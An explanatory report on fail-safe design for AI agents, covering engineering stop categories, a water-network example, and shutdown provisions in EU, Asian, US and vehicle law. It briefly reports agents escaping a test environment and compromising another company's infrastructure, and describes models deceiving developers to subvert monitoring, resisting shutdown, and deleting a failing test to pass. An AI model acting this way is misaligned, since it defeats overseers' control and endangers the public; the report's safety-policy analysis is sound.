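# Fail-safe design requirements for autonomous AI systems, and whether automated shutdown satisfies them

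## What fail-safe design means

Fail-safe design means building a system so that, when part of it fails, it ends up in a state where harm is unlikely. Railway engineers used it in the nineteenth century, and makers of chemical plants and industrial robots use it now. Lawmakers and standards bodies have begun to ask that AI systems fail safely, or at least that people be able to stop them.

AI agents have made the need for fail-safe design more pressing. An agent is an AI model together with the program that lets it act through tools, accounts or equipment, and it can act faster than anyone can read what it is doing. Some developers therefore build automated shutdown, which interrupts the agent without human action as soon as a set condition, called the trigger, occurs. Such a mechanism is often not fail-safe, because stopping the agent can also cause harm. Most of the terms for explaining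 this come from work on older machines.

### Faults, failures and safe states

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a heavy train on a slope or hot chemicals in a tank. A fault is a defect already present in the system, and a failure is the event in which the system stops doing what it should. A fault can exist long before a failure occurs, especially in software. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a drilling industry glossary entry that reproduces international definitions, treats a software bug as a fault that becomes a failure only when particular input data activate it. A second copy of the same software is therefore a poor safeguard, since input that makes one copy fail will probably make the other fail too.

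Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2017), an entry in the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a fail-safe system as one "able to enter or remain in a safe state" when a failure occurs. An older entry, Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015), has similar wording and adds that engineers should define the safe conditions for the particular application. The term itself therefore doesn't specify which state is safe for a given system.

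The railway air brake is the classic example. In its simplest form, a compressor on the locomotive supplies air through a pipe, and the air presses the brake shoes against the wheels. If a hose bursts, the air escapes and the train has no brakes. George Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869 and, in 1872, a safer one that reversed this arrangement. Each car carries its own tank of compressed air. Full pressure in the pipe holds the brakes off, and when the pressure drops, a valve on each car lets air from the tank into the brake cylinder. If a hose bursts or the train breaks in two, the brakes come on even if nobody notices the failure and no command gets through.

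Even this brake is fail-safe only against some failures, so a claim that a system is fail-safe needs to specify which failures it covers. The brake's emergency function responds to how fast the pressure falls, so a slow leak may not trigger it, as happened in the 2013 Lac-Mégantic rail disaster in Quebec. A driver who brakes repeatedly on a long descent can drain the tanks faster than they refill. Hard braking can also derail the train if the front cars brake well before the rear ones, because the rear then runs up against the front.

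The safe state for a train is usually a standstill. An airliner in flight cannot stop, because it has to keep moving to stay up. Its designers therefore have to make it fail-operational, meaning that its essential functions continue after a failure. For example, an airliner has more than one engine, each with its own controls and fuel feed, so that losing one still leaves enough thrust to reach a runway.

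A safe state can lie between a standstill and full operation. Electropedia's term *safe fall-back state* (2017) covers a safe state in which a system continues with reduced functions after reacting to a fault. An AI system might reach such a state by handing over to a fallback, which could be a simpler system, an earlier version or a person.

### What the phrase "kill switch" covers

Public debate about stopping AI relies on the phrase "kill switch", and a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 has it in the title. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) objects that the phrase makes stopping sound like a single mechanical act that switches a machine off. The phrase also conflates three arrangements that start in different places and protect against different things.

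An **emergency stop** is triggered by a person using or supervising the system. ISO's standard *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) defines it as a function that a single human action sets off. It must always be available and override every other operation, without impairing protective functions such as the release of trapped people. It stays in force until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine. The standard also requires that the person pressing the button not have to think about the effects, so the designer has to consider them beforehand and make sure that the stop creates no additional hazard.

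Emergency stops protect against dangers that a person on the spot can recognise, including ones that no designer foresaw, but only if that person acts. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston and the steps trapped him. Perez recounts that riders passed for more than twenty minutes and none pressed the marked button. The man died ten days later. ISO treats the emergency stop as an addition to other safeguards and forbids using it as a substitute. Its standard also exempts machines from having an emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk.

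An **automated shutdown** starts with a measurement. In a chemical plant, sensors report a temperature or pressure, a logic unit compares the reading with a limit, and if the reading crosses the limit, valves bring the plant to a defined safe state. In a common configuration, a loss of power or signal has the same effect, as with air brakes. Automated shutdown protects against dangers that develop too fast or too subtly for a person to catch. However, it can only respond to what its designers chose to measure, and the equipment itself can go wrong. Perez cites a Saudi petrochemical plant where investigators in 2017 found malware written to reprogram the safety controllers, which they discovered only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

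In an **ordered shutdown**, a public authority requires a company to interrupt a system. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department, citing national security, directed the AI developer Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Worldwide access to the publicly released one did not return until July 1. Such orders protect the public against dangers that a company has missed, disputes or has little incentive to act on. Anthropic disputed the danger in this case, arguing that the method of bypassing its safeguards was narrow and already known, and that no one had shown any harm.

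A firm whose equipment depended on one of those models would have lost the model for reasons unrelated to the equipment. Although the government ordered the shutdown as a protective measure, for that firm it would be another failure that its own system has to handle safely.

### Three ways for a machine to stop

Machine builders classify how a machine stops, regardless of who starts the stop, using three categories from IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), the standard on the electrical equipment of machines (IEC 60204-1). The categories differ in what happens to the power that drives the moving parts.

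| Stop category | What happens | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | A fire, where getting power off matters most |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then power goes off | Heavy moving parts; metal sheet under tension |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and power stays on | Hydraulic oil that must keep circulating; a robot pausing while someone is near |

Category 0, which engineers call an uncontrolled stop, is the closest to what most people imagine as a kill switch. The equipment maker Schneider Electric explains that a controlled stop keeps electrical power available to the machine while it comes to a stop.

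The main reason to leave the power on in an emergency is that some machines need it to stop safely. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* (2024), a trade-press article, gives the example of a cold rolling mill, which holds sheet metal under high tension. If the operator cuts the power immediately, the tension stays in the sheet and the sheet may break. A category 1 stop lets the drives lower the tension along a set ramp before cutting the power. Machines with a lot of inertia also need time to slow down before losing power. ISO adds that some auxiliary equipment, such as the magnetic chuck that grips a workpiece, may have to keep running through an emergency stop.

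A Category 2 stop leaves the machine's power on even after it stops moving, for example because hydraulic oil may have to keep circulating. Control Design rules this category out for emergency stops, which makes sense because a machine with power on its drives can still move.

One machine can combine several of these. On robot arms made by Universal Robots, the red pushbutton triggers a category 1 emergency stop. Light curtains and scanners trigger a category 2 "safeguard stop", in which the arm stands still under monitoring with its power on and may resume automatically. If the arm exceeds a safety limit or detects an internal fault, it goes into a category 1 or category 0 stop. Under the definitions above, the first of these is an emergency stop and the other two are automated shutdowns.

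Categories 1 and 2 require something to control the stop. In a rolling mill, the drives do this. If an AI agent is controlling the equipment and fails, something other than the agent has to bring the equipment to rest.

### The model and the program around it

It is therefore necessary to know which part of an agent a shutdown acts on. An AI model takes in data and produces output, often text, and cannot open a valve or spend money on its own. Perez points out that when someone asks a model to send an email, the model only emits a request. The program that holds the email account sends the email. A working agent usually has several programs: software that calls the model repeatedly, connectors to its tools, and the services at the other end.

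A shutdown can act on the model, for example when its developer withdraws it or an operator switches off the computers it runs on. The program that uses the model then receives no new output, and what it does next depends on its code. It might wait, repeat the last command, or switch to a different model, and it might also keep working through tasks already in its queue. Scheduled tasks and instructions already sent can continue after the shutdown, and Perez argues that a clean stop has to close each of them in turn.

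A shutdown can instead act on the program, by revoking the digital keys that let it use an account, closing the account or cutting a connection. The model may go on producing output, including objections to the shutdown, but nothing acts on that output. Perez therefore places the halt at the program. The program is conventional software, so conventional measures will stop it whatever the model produces.

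This seems right for an agent with one narrow route to the outside world. But an agent that can write and run code may find a second route, so revoking one key may not be enough to stop it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Perez discusses the incident at length and accepts that a stop therefore has to rely on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or get around.

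### A town's water network

In this invented example, an AI agent runs a town's water network. Every ten seconds, its model receives the tank levels and pipe pressures and produces new pump and valve settings, which a program sends to the equipment. A conventional controller, which follows fixed rules and contains no AI, stands by as the fallback.

All three kinds of stop can apply to this agent. A monitor might cut the agent off when the pressure leaves a permitted band (an automated shutdown). An operator in the control room might press a button (an emergency stop). Or a government might order the developer to withdraw the model (an ordered shutdown), and the water company might not find out until the next settings fail to arrive.

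Suppose that each of these simply switches the pumps off. The town's main pipe is two kilometres long and half a metre wide, so it holds nearly 400 tonnes of water, moving at one metre per second. When the pump stops dead, the water ahead of it keeps going for a moment and the pressure just beyond the pump falls. That change travels along the pipe as a wave, reflects at the far end and comes back as a rise in pressure. Engineers call this water hammer, and estimate its size with the Joukowsky equation:

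Δp = ρ × c × Δv

Here Δp is the change in pressure, ρ is the density of water (1,000 kilograms per cubic metre), c is the speed of the wave in the pipe (assumed to be 1,000 metres per second) and Δv is the sudden change in the water's speed (one metre per second). The pressure changes by one million pascals, or ten bar, about the pressure under 100 metres of water. If the main normally runs at five bar, the pressure cannot fall by ten, so the column of water pulls apart and leaves a pocket of vapour. When the column slams back together, the pressure spikes and can burst the pipe.

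The full surge develops when the flow stops in less time than the wave takes to travel to the far end of the pipe and back, which here is 2 × 2,000 / 1,000, or four seconds. If the pump slows to a stop over a minute, the surge is far smaller. This gradual stop would be category 1, and the pump's own drive or the conventional controller has to perform it, because the agent is out of action by then.

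A gentle stop still leaves the town without pumping. The tanks supply it for some hours and then run dry, perhaps while the fire brigade needs the hydrants. Perez describes a more severe case in which an agent takes down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restore the plants, and capacity takes days to return. Leaving the pumps at their last setting also works only briefly, because demand changes through the day and a tank can overflow or empty.

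Choosing among these outcomes is a separate design decision, but the wiring limits the options. A shutdown connected to the pumps' power supply produces a category 0 stop every time it triggers, which risks a surge. If the shutdown instead cuts off the agent's access to the equipment and the conventional controller takes over, water keeps moving after the agent stops.

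## What AI laws require

Whether the law requires the water company to build such a mechanism depends on where the company operates, what the agent is for and who built it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules. One provision covers how a person can stop the system, and another covers how the system handles its own faults. A mechanism can satisfy one provision and fail the other. Few countries outside the EU have a binding rule on stopping AI. In the United States, the most specific text is a bill that Congress has not passed.

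### Which systems the EU rules cover

The AI Act's rules on stopping apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Draft guidelines from the European Commission describe two ways a system can qualify. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as those on medical devices. It can also serve one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include infrastructure. *AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, mentions AI intended as a "safety component" in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

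So the water agent is high-risk if it is a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of that term in July 2026. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure endangers them. Under the preamble, a system has no safety function if its maker intends it solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation.

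A provider probably couldn't use that passage to avoid the definition by selling the water agent as a way to save electricity. The second half of the definition does not depend on purpose, and an agent that can burst a main or leave the hydrants dry endangers people when it fails. The classification is still open to argument. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, another law firm's reading of the draft guidelines, describes the infrastructure category as a narrow gateway with several conditions, all of which must be met. Even for a use listed in Annex III, a provider may conclude that its own system poses no significant risk, but it must document that assessment and show it to the authorities on request.

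The new definition also affects automated shutdowns. A monitor that cuts off a misbehaving agent exists to prevent risks, so if it uses AI, it is likely to be a safety component and could be high-risk even if the agent is not. A monitor that compares pressure with a fixed limit falls outside the Act, which covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs.

The Act divides the duties between two parties. The provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. A water company that commissions an agent and runs it under its own name is both. Perez explains that a company can also become a provider without meaning to, if it rebrands someone else's high-risk system as its own, makes a substantial modification or puts the system to a new purpose. A water company that connected a general office assistant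 to its pumps would probably become a provider this way. The assistant's original maker would then have to give the water company information and technical access, but the Act ties those duties to proving compliance and does not mention stopping the system. The duty to provide a way to stop the system can therefore fall on the party less able to stop it.

### Article 14: a stop that a person can use

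Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 4(e), the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to intervene in its operation, or to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

This duty is qualified. Providers must enable overseers to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. A provider of software that ranks job applications might argue that a stop button adds nothing, since the recruiter can ignore the ranking. That argument seems unlikely to succeed for an agent that resets a town's pumps every ten seconds.

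The provider can either build the stop into the system, where that is technically feasible, or specify a measure for the deployer to put in place. For example, the water agent's provider could require the water company to install a switch that hands the pumps to the conventional controller. Perez notes that the provider has to assess the oversight measures in its technical documentation and describe them in the instructions for use. He also cites recital 73 in the Act's preamble, under which the system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override.

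The Act does not define "safe state" or explain how a system reaches one, and Perez found no other AI instrument that does. The electrotechnical definitions of fail-safe also leave the choice of state to the designer. In practice, the provider has to choose the state and be ready to justify it.

The requirement to "come to a halt" applies to the AI system. In a water network, where a rule requiring everything to stop would be a bad one, the pumps are arguably separate equipment. On that reading, the agent meets the requirement if it stops issuing settings while the conventional controller keeps the water moving. The case for compliance is weaker if the agent halts and leaves the pumps at their last setting, because that state is safe only until demand changes. The text does not settle whether the pumps are part of the AI system, so it would help for a provider to document which equipment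 it includes.

Article 14 requires that a person can interrupt an AI system, but it does not require anyone to approve each action. An operator could not sensibly approve new valve settings six times a minute, for example. In a non-binding guide to Article 14, Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), accepts that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable, but argues that people must never hand over control completely. One of the guide's examples is an insulin pump in which a faulty sensor misreads the patient's blood, the AI system proposes the wrong dose, and no doctor checks it.

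### Article 15: coping with faults

Automated shutdown is relevant to a different provision, Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings. Technical and organisational measures to achieve this are mandatory. Providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". A provider can therefore choose a method other than redundancy, or a form of redundancy other than a fail-safe plan.

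The EU AI Act's *Recital 75* explains what the drafters meant by fail-safe plans: "mechanisms enabling the system to safely interrupt its operation". The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Recital 75* gives two occasions for interruption, certain anomalies and operation outside "certain predetermined boundaries". A monitor that cuts off the water agent when the pressure leaves a permitted band fits this description well. However, the recital offers the mechanism only as an example, and recitals help interpret a regulation but don't create duties.

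The AI Act therefore requires a high level of resilience but doesn't explicitly require automated shutdown. A provider that leaves out a fail-safe plan has to reach that level in some other way, which would be difficult for the water agent. If the model starts to produce absurd settings overnight, something other than a second copy of the same model has to keep them from reaching the pumps.

AESIA's separate guide on robustness gives a more practical idea of what a regulator may look for. Under the guide, the provider should document limits for each measure of robustness and give the deployer the means to observe and report when the system exceeds them, for instance when the model's outputs go out of range. These limits could also be used to trigger an automated shutdown.

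Paragraph 5 of the same article also affects the shutdown mechanism, because it requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter how a system is used or how it performs. An automated shutdown is an obvious target, since anyone who can forge its trigger can take the agent out of service.

An automated pressure monitor helps with Article 15 but doesn't meet Article 14, because it gives the operator no way to stop the agent. Whether automation could ever replace the human stop is a separate question about what people must control. A stop button lets the operator intervene, but it helps only when someone is watching. A sensible design would probably let either the monitor or the operator trigger the same changeover to the conventional controller.

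### What the deployer has to do

Article 26 of the EU AI Act covers the deployer, the company that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Under paragraph 5, if the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used according to the instructions, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority.

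The deployer's own judgement triggers this duty, and Perez argues that deployers are poorly placed to make that judgement. The deployer monitors the system using instructions written by the provider, and usually cannot inspect the model. It may also lack the technical means to halt parts of the system that other firms control. A water company, however, can measure pressures and tank levels without the provider's help, so it may know that something is wrong before the provider does, although not why.

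Article 26 requires the deployer to suspend use but does not mention a safe state. Suspending use is easy if a conventional controller is standing by. Without a fallback, the company would have to choose between running an agent it believes to be risky and leaving the town without pumping. The duty to suspend is therefore a practical reason to keep a fallback ready, though the Act does not expressly require deployers to have one.

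Public authorities act more slowly. According to Perez, a market surveillance authority can give a company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk, and providers have between two and 15 days to report a serious incident. No authority has the power to use the Article 14 stop itself, and nobody has to confirm that a suspended system has stopped running. These provisions can keep a bad system from doing further damage over the following weeks, but they cannot protect the pipe from the surge in the water main, which develops within four seconds.

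The Commission can also act on the general-purpose models on which many agents run, by requiring a model's provider to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The effect on the water company would be much like that of the American order of June 2026.

### When the EU duties begin

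The high-risk requirements in Articles 14, 15 and 26 of the EU AI Act do not apply yet. They were due on August 2, 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for systems in Annex III, including those used in water supply, and August 2, 2028 for safety components of products under Annex I. Machinery now falls under its own regulation, which is to adopt equivalent requirements by August 2, 2028.

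If a provider lawfully places a type and model of high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's duties do not apply to it until its design changes significantly. The provider can keep selling units of the same design. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

This creates an awkward incentive, because a provider that puts the water agent into service in November 2027 could avoid the stop requirement for as long as it leaves the design unchanged, unless the customer is a public authority. Many towns run their own water supply, so that exception may matter a good deal in this sector. AI agents also change often, and replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change, but the amending regulation does not specify whether it does.

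### How rare binding stop rules are

Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, international principles, technical standards and company policies. He looked for a public authority's binding power to order a halt, a private party's binding duty to carry one out, or a binding duty to build in the capacity to halt. Only seven instruments have at least one of these: the EU AI Act, two Korean statutes, a Vietnamese law, two sets of Chinese rules and a Californian statute on labelling AI-generated content.

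Of the seven laws, only the EU AI Act, the older Korean statute and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The measures in the other four apply to a service, a licence or a flow of content, so the system itself can keep running. Only the EU AI Act specifies the state in which the system should end up. None of the seven specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

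The count depends partly on what Perez included. Several of the forty instruments, such as the developers' own safety policies, were never meant to be legally binding. He also left out laws on activities that existed before AI was used in them, such as vehicle codes. These laws may require a stop whether or not the machine uses AI. The survey supports the claim that AI-specific law contains little about stopping, but a self-driving lorry may still be subject to a stop rule in other law.

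It also matters which of the three kinds of requirement a country adopts. Perez had two language models code 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and examined those in which a stop would have been possible but none existed. Of the 35 such cases involving agentic systems, 30 lacked technology that someone would have had to build and five lacked the legal authority to act. Among systems that did not act on their own, 467 cases lacked the legal authority and 71 lacked the technology. The agentic group is small, half of its cases of missing technology involve vehicles, and Perez warns that the coding of autonomy is the least reliable part of the data. Still, the result suggests that a power to order a halt will achieve little for agents unless a separate rule requires someone to build the means to carry it out.

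### Korea, Vietnam and China

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has provided for "emergency shutdown" since 2020. The head of any central government agency can ask a developer, provider or user to activate it when necessary "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister may only recommend building the capability. A company could therefore receive a valid request to activate a shutdown that it never built, and might well cite that as good cause for not complying. Perez also doubts that the power could work in an emergency, because it is spread across central government with no dedicated institution behind it.

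Korea's newer Framework Act on AI took effect in January 2026 and does not fix this problem. It requires companies to manage risks throughout a system's life and to respond to safety accidents, and providers of high-impact AI must assign people to oversee it. The minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation of those duties, but only after an investigation. Perez counts the provision as a binding stop because a company might have to withdraw its system to comply. The Act mentions emergency shutdown once, in a clause that funds research on how to implement it.

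Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, allocates responsibilities more clearly. When a serious incident occurs, developers and providers must promptly apply technical measures to fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system, and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help remedy it. The state can also require a suspension when necessary. Perez considers this the most complete allocation of responsibilities in any national law he examined. Its weakness as a fail-safe rule is that the duty to act starts only after a serious incident. However, for systems already running when the law took effect, the authority can request a stop before any incident if it determines that they pose a risk of serious harm. This power applies during a transition of 12 to 18 months.

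The Chinese rules have a different purpose, mainly to control information, and offer little guidance to engineers working on physical equipment such as pumps. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI services, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it. Regulators can order the service suspended if the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. Measures on human-like interactive AI, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026. They require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and store the relevant records. This record-keeping duty is unusual, and it is useful because investigators will want to know what the system was doing when it stopped.

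Perez found no binding AI statute as of July 2026 in the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore or Switzerland. A water company in one of those countries has to look for fail-safe requirements in the rules for its sector and in general safety law.

### What United States law requires now

No federal statute requires AI developers or users to be able to stop an AI system. An executive order of June 2026 directs officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government early access to their most capable models. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies joined in September, recommends internal controls and outside audits but does not cover halting a system. The June order to Anthropic was based on export-control powers, which are poorly suited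 to dealing with a system that malfunctions domestically.

State laws mostly require developers to disclose information. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must disclose it to an authority within 24 hours. As Perez points out, neither law gives the authorities that receive these reports any power to interrupt the model.

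California's AI Transparency Act comes closest to requiring a shutdown, although its aim is to label AI-generated content. If a licensee modifies a generative AI system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out, and the licensee must stop using the system. The revocation does not affect other licensees.

Two failed Californian bills went further. One, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. Developers would have had to set out in advance the conditions for a shutdown, taking into account the risk that it would disrupt critical infrastructure. The requirement did not extend to the tools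 and accounts through which a deployed agent acts, so an agent's unfinished tasks could have continued after a "full" shutdown.

The PAUSE Act of 2026, a bill on companion chatbots, came much closer to requiring an automated shutdown. If a user gave a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, the operator would have had to stop the chatbot from responding until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange. The bill specified a trigger, an effect and a condition for restarting, which is more than most laws in force specify. But the safe state can be hard to choose, since silence may not be safe for a person in crisis.

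### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main U.S. federal proposal on shutdown is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). Representative Ted Lieu introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026, with one co-sponsor, Representative Moran, and it went to a subcommittee.

The bill targets a few large companies. It would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. It would apply to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through an online service or interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting affiliates. The Secretary of Homeland Security would review these definitions every year. The bill would not apply to the water company, but it might apply to the developer of the model inside the company's agent.

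Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference, meaning the running of the model to produce output
- terminate users' access
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

The Secretary would have to write the rule within 90 days of enactment, but voluntary standards on how to shut a system down would not be due until day 180. Companies could therefore have to follow the rule three months before the guidance is available.

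In writing the rule, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated framework for responding to evidence of a credible risk. The milder measures include slowing the model down, reducing its computing power, disabling a single capability, and moving an operation that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. This last measure is the closest the bill comes to fail-safe design, because a replacement takes over the operation. But the Secretary would only have to consider it, along with the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and could leave both out of the final rule.

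The government's emergency power depends on a "covered incident". One kind is unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The other kinds require no harm: interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario". The last covers a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could include a coding agent that deletes a failing test so that the test suite passes. Keeping such cases out would depend largely on the requirement that any order be proportionate.

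The definition also excludes events in red-teaming or other structured testing. This exclusion would matter in a case like the OpenAI incident of July 2026, which began during a test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so there is a good argument that the exclusion no longer applies once an agent reaches the open internet, though the text would be clearer if it made this explicit.

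If the Secretary determines, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that an incident has occurred, the Secretary could issue an order. The company would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm to the government that it had complied. The government would then verify compliance by audit or inspection. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and if the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also appeal to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for violations in general and $20 million a day for violations connected with an emergency order.

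The most important part of the bill for the water company is the requirement to notify users "as soon as practicable" after an order, not before the model stops. The agent's builder would therefore still have to assume that settings can stop arriving without warning. The bill also does not define a safe state, and Perez observes that it does not specify the order in which a company should apply the measures. It would require developers to be able to stop their models, but would leave the safety of systems that depend on those models largely to the systems' operators.

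### The rules compared

The table shows what each of the main provisions would stop and who would trigger the stop. The entries on Asia and California follow Perez.

| Rule | Legal force | Who or what starts the stop | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Binding, "as appropriate and proportionate"; from December 2027 or August 2028 | A person overseeing the system | The AI system, in a safe state |
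| EU AI Act, Article 15(4), with recital 75 | Resilience binding from the same dates; fail-safe plan optional | The system's own mechanism, on an anomaly or a crossed limit | The AI system's operation |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Binding from the same dates | The deployer, on reason to consider that there is a risk | The deployer's use of the system |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Duty to comply with a request; building the capability only recommended | The head of a central government agency | The technology or service |
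| Korea, Framework Act on AI | Binding | The science minister, after an investigation | The company's provision of the system |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Binding | The developer, provider or state, after a serious incident | The AI system |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Binding | The provider, on finding illegal content; the regulator | The content; the service |
| China, human-like interactive AI measures (2026) | Binding | The provider, on a major security threat; the regulator | The service or some of its functions |
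| California, AI Transparency Act | Binding | The provider, when a licensee disables labelling | The licensee's use |
| California, SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | The developer, under conditions set in advance | Training, the model and its derivatives |
| U.S. House of Representatives, AI Kill Switch Act | Bill, not passed | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security after an incident | Model output, user access or the whole system |

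## What rules for vehicles, machinery, trading and infrastructure require

Laws on AI contain little about stopping, but many older industry rules cover it in detail. Cars, factory machines and trading programs already interrupt themselves, so regulators have had to decide what triggers the interruption, how it should end and what a person must still be able to do. The vehicle rules are the most detailed and the closest to the case of an AI agent, because a self-driving car cannot safely cut its power at speed.

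### Cars with a driver in reserve

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake within a motorway lane at up to 130 km/h. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. While the system is active, it does all the driving, including handling failures. The driver can attend to something else but must stay belted in the seat and able to take over.

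When the system meets something it cannot handle, it issues a "transition demand", a request that the driver take over. Roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, the approaching end of the motorway or a system failure can all cause one. The system also issues one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It keeps driving while it waits for the driver to take over. It may slow the car but generally may not stop it, and it must escalate the warning within four seconds.

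If the driver still does not respond, the system starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings the car to a standstill. The system switches on the hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. The car should stop wherever the risk is lowest, which may be the hard shoulder or, if the system cannot change lanes, its current lane. To be approved for speeds above 60 km/h, a system must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre.

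The manoeuvre may start no earlier than ten seconds after the demand. This minimum wait protects the driver from being rushed, and the regulation sets no maximum. At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared then takes another nine seconds and 160 metres, so the whole sequence takes at least 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre if the car does not slow down earlier. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system has to issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the event.

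The rules allow even more time when a driver falls asleep. The system must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking and head movement, have shown in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. It then gives a warning, and must issue the transition demand if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds. If a manufacturer used all the time allowed, the car could travel for 55 seconds, or about two kilometres, before the manoeuvre began.

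Such a long wait is acceptable only because the system can still drive. In a severe failure, such as the loss of an electronic control unit or of the brakes, the manoeuvre may start immediately and the car may brake harder. The system may then be unable to meet the regulation's other requirements, so the regulation requires only that it aim to enable a safe handover to the driver. The manufacturer must declare in advance which failures count as severe.

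If a collision is imminent, the system instead performs an "emergency manoeuvre", braking as hard as necessary or swerving, and carries on driving once the danger has passed. The system shuts itself down only after a minimum risk manoeuvre. The car must not then move again without manual input, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until the engine has been restarted.

According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed provisions limit this. Steering overrides the system only above a threshold of force and duration, so that an accidental knock has no effect. During a minimum risk manoeuvre, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the system confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance by checking that they are looking at the road. The system may delay deactivation during an emergency manoeuvre, and it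 may suppress driver input that would cause a collision.

These exceptions make sense in a car, where a startled driver can do more damage in a second than the system would. But they also mean that software determines whether the driver is fit to take over, and the software could be wrong. If the water agent could refuse an operator's command in the same way, the operator would need another way to override it that did not depend on the agent's own assessment.

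### Vehicles with nobody to take over

A driverless shuttle has no driver to take over. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area, run between fixed points or park themselves. The European Commission amended it in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), but the details below come from the original text.

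The regulation defines a "minimal risk condition" as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". The vehicle reaches it through a minimal risk manoeuvre. This is a weaker standard than the usual idea of a safe state, because a stopped vehicle can still be in danger from traffic behind it. The regulation therefore requires the vehicle to stop "in the safest possible place", given the traffic and the road.

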